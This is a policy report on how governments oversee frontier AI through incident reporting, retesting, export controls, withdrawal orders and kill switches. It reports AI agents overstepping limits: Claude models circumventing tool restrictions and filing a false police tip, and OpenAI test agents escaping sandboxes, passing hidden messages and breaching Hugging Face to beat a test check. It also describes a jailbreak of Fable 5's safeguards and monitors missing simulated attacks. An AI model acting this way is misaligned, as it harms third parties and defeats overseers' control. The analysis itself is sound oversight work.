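It is also hard to tell whether companies obey the rest of the law. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted the wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said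 at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Cal OES won't publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more favourable view of SB 53, calling it a critical first step and judging it by whether it produces evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government verifies what they claim. But the study concludes that California needs more outside evaluators and must make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. The team knows the subject well, but not all its members are disinterested, since one has moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic.

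Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's narrowness is a strength because it leaves room for experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is a sensible aim, but officials can't base rules on demonstrated risks unless they hear about them. The July attack demonstrated such a risk, and California's reporting system didn't require anyone to tell the state. OpenAI has since asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On November 18 the state government proposed wider incident reporting and mandatory outside oversight, as set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

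### Anthropic's October disclosure

Many incidents are much less serious than the July attack, and developers decide for themselves whether to publish them. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several actions Claude models had taken on real websites. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a university's server. It got around restrictions on data, in one case querying a state agency's database without paying the fee. It also submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool.

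Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. It said the real-world impact was minimal, briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had searched. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often Claude behaves this way.

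In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. On July 18, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. On a police website about unsolved murders, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching a description near the scene. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

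Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the nine days. To shorten the 72, a rule would have to require monitoring, such as reviewing the logs promptly whenever a model has live internet access.

None of the three reporting rules would clearly have applied to the tip:

- **SB 53** required no report, because the tip injured nobody and didn't deceive Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model and may fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. If the law had applied, Anthropic would have had until October 13.
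- **The RAISE Act** wasn't in force, and its triggers are the same. Its 72 hours would have ended on October 1 if Anthropic had classified the incident on the day it found it.
- **The EU code** covers serious harm, which a tip in a spam folder didn't cause.

The other cases come slightly closer to requiring a report. If it was serious, breaking into the university's server might count as a cybersecurity breach, which the EU code requires developers to report within five days. Using a link shortener to get around the limits on Claude's web tool resembles deceiving a developer, which can trigger a report under SB 53, because Anthropic had set those limits. But the deception must also show a greater risk of catastrophe, and using a link shortener seems unlikely to do so.

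Even if the incident had been reportable, the police might not have been warned, because all three rules require reports to go to a government office, not to the victim. Anthropic notified Philadelphia voluntarily. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions six reports of unexpected model behaviour that OpenAI published in September, also voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that reveal more attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

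### Testing a model again

Further government tests can show whether an incident was a one-off. After release, testers also know which jailbreaks users have found and which tools customers have connected to the model.

AISI included Mythos 5 in its July tests on the live internet, several weeks after the model's launch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models, so the result is good evidence about the underlying model but weaker evidence about what ordinary customers would experience with the safeguards on.

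The testing agency and usually the developer see the test results, but the public sees them only if one of the two publishes them. Tests also can't show how people are using a model. A government that wants to know whether criminals are using it still needs the developer's records or reports from victims.

### Open-weight models

Testing is the most useful of these methods for open-weight models. Officials can download the weights, run the model on secure computers and repeat the tests whenever they like, without the developer's permission.

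Monitoring use is much harder. Cloud companies that host an open-weight model can monitor their own customers' use of it, but not the use of private copies. The EU code suggests indirect methods for any model, such as searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of use. These searches can find examples of misuse, but they can't show how common it is.

Incident reports have the same gap. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but a developer that can't see how people use its model may never discover one. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, but a hacked company may not know which model the attacker used.

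### Evidence for a withdrawal

An incident alone rarely shows that a government should take a model off the market. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that OpenAI's July attack left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had and how they differed from the public versions. An authority considering a withdrawal would need answers to those, and to several more:

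- Which version of the model was involved, and were its safeguards on?
- How often does the behaviour occur, out of how many comparable uses?
- How severe is the harm, and is it continuing?
- Could the developer stop it by banning an account, removing a tool or tightening the safeguards?
- Would a withdrawal work, or do attackers already have a copy or an equally capable alternative?
- Who depends on the model, and what would they lose?

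Judged by these questions, the Philadelphia tip probably didn't justify withdrawing Haiku 4.5. The harm was small, and Anthropic ended the testing process that had caused it. Switching off the model would have deprived its customers of it without making the police any safer.

A report with only the four items California requires would answer few of these questions. Reports under the EU code cover more, including the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and any pattern of near misses. Officials would still need the power to demand logs and question staff, because the developer chooses what goes into its report and has a commercial interest in keeping the model on sale.

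Officials may have to act with less information if people are in immediate danger. A short suspension with a fixed end date needs less evidence than a permanent withdrawal, because it does less harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

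## What happened when the US government forced Fable 5 offline?

Fable 5 was offline from the evening of June 12, 2026, three days after its launch, until July 1. Anthropic and the government gave conflicting accounts of the flaw that prompted the Commerce Department's order, and the government didn't publish its evidence.

### The launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Fable 5's safeguards were important because a user who got past all of them would have something close to Mythos 5.

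Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers that guard against hacking to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that fools the classifiers only slightly should then unlock answers to those requests but not to dangerous ones.

Officials knew the launch was coming. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards beforehand without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks many kinds of prohibited help. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had given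 notice several times and the government hadn't objected. Neither side has published a document that would settle whether the government approved the release.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year. Around the start of June, the administration threatened it with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the customer was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat.

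### June 11 and 12

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon had little obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. It had invested roughly $13 billion in Anthropic, and the shutdown affected its cloud business, the Miami Herald reported.

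At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the five had also found a workaround. Only Amazon's findings have reached an outside expert, so nobody can check whether the others had found anything of their own.

Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The government called again at 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The models were still running when the deadline passed. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that President Trump approved the decision to cut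 off access.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice the company needed a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

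Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### Why everyone lost access

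Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It already blocked access from inside China, but that kind of block relies on location, which doesn't show whether a user in Boston is American or French. Checking nationality is even harder for business customers, because one account may serve a whole office or an app whose users Anthropic never deals with.

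On the first evening, Anthropic had to choose between shutting off everyone and risking prosecution each time a foreigner gained access. It could perhaps have built a system for checking passports and reopened the models to Americans later. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring the company's foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

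Officials had spent the day asking Anthropic by phone to take the models down altogether, and turned to export controls when it didn't. Those controls deal with exports and foreign persons, so they offered no direct way to forbid sales to Americans. The result was still the global shutdown officials had asked for, though it isn't known whether Lutnick expected that when he signed the letter. Lawyers disagree about whether export law allowed the order at all.

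### How serious was the flaw?

The fullest independent description of Amazon's research comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the report privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

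By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, working by hand and in several steps. A script that proves a flaw is gone can also show how to exploit it in an unrepaired system. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

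The administration considered the jailbreak serious. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, the president's adviser, wrote that it got past the barrier between the consumer model and the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and that such a bypass was almost certain to be serious. Anthropic called the flaws minor and the technique routine defensive work. It tested the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify the flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

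An administration official responded to this comparison by telling Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the few flaws Amazon found matter less than what else the same trick might get a much stronger model to do.

Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but not how far a skilled attacker could have taken the technique. Anthropic replies that the jailbreak reached only into the safety margin. The government would need evidence of someone getting further, and it has published none.

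A later finding by CAISI also favours Anthropic. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The original safeguards were in place on June 12, so the finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency. But the only public account of it is Anthropic's, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious weakness.

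Officials may have had another reason to act. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials hadn't mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion was the real reason, the talks addressed the wrong problem, because a better classifier on Fable 5 would not stop an intruder who was already using Mythos.

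### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take the model down and that Amodei had declined. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A senior White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

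A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said it received a 90-minute ultimatum about a threat that nobody would describe, followed by a letter that also left out any description. By the evening of June 12, officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and it had to work out which report they were relying on.

These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic didn't take Fable 5 down when officials asked, and it said publicly that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to a recall. Whether it also refused to repair the flaw is unproven. A company could reasonably refuse to shut a model down within 90 minutes but agree to fix the problem within a week. Neither side has released a record of Friday's calls, so outsiders can't tell what repair officials asked for, whether Anthropic offered one, or how long it would have had to complete it.

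### Customers, allies and the security profession

Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could switch to a weaker one. The Glasswing partners, which included organisations abroad, lost more because no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies, but it named no country and gave no measure of the damage. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government.

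Anthropic had a great deal at stake. According to Fortune (2026), the company had filed confidentially for a share sale weeks earlier and was last valued at more than $900 billion.

Security professionals protested within two days. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. The signatories argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The first signatories included Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. By June 16 the letter had nearly 150 signatures. In *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models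 can't do defensive security research".

The letter is good evidence of how much defenders value such models, but weaker evidence about the flaw, since Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed. Her own judgment carries more weight, although she got the report from Anthropic and opposed the controls on principle. She had helped renegotiate earlier international controls on hacking software, which were worded so broadly that they threatened to delay the sharing of information about flaws.

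### The negotiations and the partial release

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and the talks continued almost daily. Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, according to Fortune, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations named in an annex, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. Fable 5 stayed under the order.

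Mythos 5, the less protected model, therefore came back first. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model, since they could name every organisation on the list but not every member of the public. It makes less sense if the jailbreak was the main danger, because Mythos 5 users had fewer safeguards to get past.

### The terms of the full release

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. He wrote that they were no longer needed after a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Cyber Security News (2026) lists the three commitments he cited:

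- detecting and reporting security risks before others find them
- working with the government on how to release current and future models
- disclosing any malicious activity that involves Fable or Mythos

Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. For models that advance national security capabilities, it will give the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and lend staff to help with the tests. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised computing power for government research and support for a voluntary industry-wide standard. Part of this continued earlier work with CAISI. The published accounts list no penalty for breaking the commitments and no end date.

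Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more partners at home and abroad.

The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so the fix does little to stop someone who wants only what Amazon obtained. It improves security only to the extent that the method could have produced something more harmful. Amazon, which had raised the alarm, helped with the fix and was satisfied with it. Its cloud security chief wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the restored model gave adversaries no significant new capabilities.

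Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the restored Fable 5 solved 54.8 percent of tasks at the first attempt on APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering. That was roughly 10 points lower than in June, but still above Opus 4.8's 45.3 percent. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

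### Notice, evidence and appeal

Anthropic's customers got no notice, although the company gives them at least 60 days when it retires a public model. Short notice is defensible if a dangerous jailbreak is spreading, because a warning would also give attackers time to use it, but officials never said publicly that anyone outside a research team had used this one. They also knew about the launch in advance, so they could have raised their doubts about the safeguards before customers came to depend on the model.

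The evidence received little outside scrutiny. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and said no such review was required. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI but didn't explain what it had tested in the day or so between Amazon's call and the letter.

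There was also no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would probably score low on the first three and higher on the last, because it relied on ordinary requests. Anthropic drew up the scale after a dispute in which it had argued that other models could do the same thing, and under the first criterion, that argument lowers a jailbreak's score. Officials may want to give more weight to the strength of the model behind the safeguards.

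Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. Members of Congress questioned the order, beginning with a letter on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), but they had no power to suspend it. The Atlantic Council argues that a written finding would have given Anthropic something to contest, and that emergency orders should expire after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. A 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened this shutdown, which lasted 19 days, but a written finding could have helped from the first evening by telling Anthropic what it had to fix.

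## Which models can a withdrawal order reach?

A withdrawal order works best on a hosted model, because only a few companies hold its weights. It is much less effective once customers, the public or thieves have copies, and it may not apply to a model that the developer uses only internally.

### Hosted models

Withdrawing even a hosted model means shutting it off on every service that offers it, and developers often sell the same model through their own apps and several cloud companies.

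Amazon's customers could get Fable 5 through two services, according to AWS (2026). Anthropic operated one of them, Claude Platform on AWS, so it could switch the model off there itself. The other, Amazon Bedrock, ran on Amazon's systems. AWS's *Data protection* says that Amazon copies each developer's model software into accounts that the developer can't enter, one in every region where Bedrock operates. Anthropic therefore had to ask Amazon to turn the model off on Bedrock. Amazon posted a notice about the change roughly four hours after the Commerce Department's order arrived, according to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

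The request worked because both companies cooperated. If a developer refused, a government might have to send orders to the developer's cloud partners as well.

A shutdown also affects products that other companies have built on the model. When Fable 5 went offline, running sessions failed with errors and new requests went to a weaker model, according to *The State of AI*. A weaker substitute may be fine for a chatbot, but it can break software tested only with the stronger model. Customers can prepare by testing a second model, ideally one from a different developer. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig also advised developers and customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do in June.

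Models are harder to reach when they are installed privately. Some developers let a business run a model on its own computers, usually to keep confidential data inside the company. Poolside's *Bedrock privacy*, for example, describes installations of its AI software that run models on local processors. A developer can stop updating such a copy and ask the customer to delete it, but unless the software must connect to the developer to run, the model keeps working until the customer turns it off. An order would therefore have to cover the customers too, and the developer's sales records would identify them.

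### Open-weight models

Nobody has a complete list of the people who hold an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and published its weights in early November. The model's download page on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, explains how to run it on one's own machines. An American order might get Hugging Face, a US company, to remove the page. But Moonshot is in Beijing and could offer the files elsewhere, and existing copies would still work.

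The model's size limits who can run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even when each is compressed to four bits (half a byte), far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people will probably use the model through a company that hosts it, and a government could order hosting companies in its own country to stop offering it. That would cut off many casual users, but not foreign governments or well-funded criminals with their own hardware.

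Moonshot tried to make its new Kimi model less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training data and practice tasks. The company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limits of AI hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user can't unlock a skill the model never learned.

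The effect was fairly small, though. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot had kept general coding skills, which probably explains much of the remaining improvement, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program. Someone with enough computers could also train the model on the missing material. Moonshot's decision also doesn't bind other developers, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

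Open-weight models also limit how long withdrawing a hosted model remains useful. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models in overall ability. In July, Britain's AISI found that two other open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier on cyber skills, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (reported in Import AI, 2026). If gaps of this size persist, withdrawing a hosted model keeps its abilities from the public for a few months, until people can download something similar.

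### Stolen weights and copied abilities

A withdrawal order to a developer doesn't bind someone who has stolen the model, so governments have to concentrate on preventing theft. Each additional place that stores the weights must be protected, including the cloud accounts that make a model available around the world. If investigators learn where a stolen copy is running, they can ask the company that owns those computers to shut it down, but a foreign intelligence agency would probably run the copy on its own computers.

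A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model itself. In a method called distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Withdrawing the first model cuts off the supply of new answers but leaves the second model as capable as before.

Safeguards can reduce what distillation passes on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Kimi K3 might have matched Western models on standard tests but lagged at hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests. Answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of those skills. This is plausible, but blocking the answers didn't hold Moonshot back for long. Three months after K3's launch, more training had raised the score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 33.3 to 81 percent.

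### The break-in at Hugging Face

A control on release doesn't cover internal deployment, where the most serious known AI security incident of 2026 happened. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards in its customers' versions so that it could measure the model's full ability.

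The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network that downloaded packages for them. During training in May, agents had discovered that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory and trick it into sending their own requests to the internet.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. One of its teams noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and leaving messages in folder names.

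Agents that were stuck on their tasks searched the internet for solutions. On July 10 one of them found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. Over the next two days, agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on the company's servers and take control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but found no tampering with public models.

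Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept hacking because they had read online that the test also checked whether they had found an answer by the intended method, and they wanted to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. Some agents recognised that the hacking was wrong and declined to join in, while others had doubts but continued after another agent told them to go ahead.

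Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert on July 19 finally prompted OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. The next day, the company connected the activity to Hugging Face.

The research model hadn't been released, so an order to withdraw it from the market would have achieved nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been generally available since July 9, also took part in the break-in. But cutting off its customers wouldn't have stopped an internal test, and the customers had the safer version. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

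According to OpenAI (2026), the company itself withdrew the research model by deactivating and encrypting it and restricting researchers' access to it. To force an unwilling company to do the same, a government would need power over how developers use and store models, in addition to any power over release.

### Stronger models that stay internal

The gap may be growing. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

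The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how badly the tests went. But there is public evidence of the models' ability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Keeping such models internal would make them harder for criminals to misuse, but it wouldn't prevent another accident like the one in July. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

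Strict rules on release could encourage companies to keep more models to themselves. A developer could use its strongest model internally and sell the results, such as new software or scientific discoveries, without giving customers access to it.

### Built-in shutdown mechanisms

After the July break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The switch would be a set of technical steps the company takes to stop a model, not a physical button, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

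The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that attackers would target such a mechanism. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in the part that provided this access. The piece argues that a required kill switch would likewise be a deliberate weakness, and a dangerous one as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip put private messages at risk, while a kill switch could make services unavailable.

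Supporters can reply that developers of hosted models already have this ability. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours without any special mechanism, and anyone who took over its systems could presumably have done the same. *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as requiring companies to maintain the capability, so officials wouldn't need their own switch. This answers much of the objection for hosted models, though a developer could still create a new weakness by building a separate control system and protecting it badly.

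The objection is much stronger for switches outside the developer's own servers. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Such chips could in principle stop stolen and open-weight models, which an order to a developer can't do. But whoever controlled the authorisations, or an attacker who broke into the system, could also shut down other people's computers. The think tank wrote that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips, and that current versions aren't secure enough against sophisticated attackers.

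It is also unclear whether a switch would work against a model that resisted. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats as science fiction the idea that an AI could change its servers' passwords and lock out its operators. No one has reported that the July agents did this, but they did gain administrator access to an OpenAI cluster. Developers should therefore keep shutdown controls on systems that their agents can't reach.

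A switch is useful only if someone notices the problem and decides to act. OpenAI could have stopped its test on June 27, but its staff misjudged the alert. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Twenty attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitor reliably caught only eight, Axios reported.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered any of its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. That would have avoided the mistake of June 27, but false alarms would also stop legitimate work. An unnecessary interruption does little harm to a research test but might do serious harm at a hospital or power company.

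### Measures short of shutdown

Developers can often deal with a problem without shutting down the whole model. They can limit who uses it, as Anthropic did when it restored Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. They can also block particular functions, such as internet access or help with exploiting software flaws.

Businesses that use AI agents can set their own limits on them. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can stop one request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's entire account. According to Axios, it also blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. A business could therefore stop a single malfunctioning agent while the rest of its work carried on.

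Limiting how fast each account can query a model gives monitoring more time to work. If each independent attempt at an attack has a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. That takes less than two hours at 1,000 attempts a day, but about a week at 10 a day. Attackers can get around the limit by opening more accounts, so the developer also has to check who its customers are.

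Developers can also limit how much computing a model uses on each task. OpenAI found that the agents behind most of the July activity had used exceptionally high reasoning effort, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. A lower limit might have ended many of those attempts before the agents reached Hugging Face. It would also have made the test less informative, since OpenAI was trying to find out what the model could do at its best.

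## Did export control law allow the order?

Export control law probably allowed the Commerce Department to restrict who could handle the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law gave much weaker support for cutting off foreigners who only used the models, which was the main purpose of the June order. No court ruled on the question, because the department withdrew the order less than three weeks later.

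### Items, exports and licences

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of items with both civilian and military uses. It gives the president broad authority over such exports and, unlike earlier export statutes, does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

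The regulations cover "items", which can be physical goods, software or technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the plans for a jet engine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers almost everything in the United States, along with American items abroad. But most of these items can go to most countries without a licence. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

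An export is usually a shipment or transmission out of the country, but a deemed export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule applies to people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. It covers technology and source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, but expressly excludes object code, the version that a computer runs.

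A deemed export also requires a "release", which means that the foreign person either inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives the technology or code in a spoken or written exchange.

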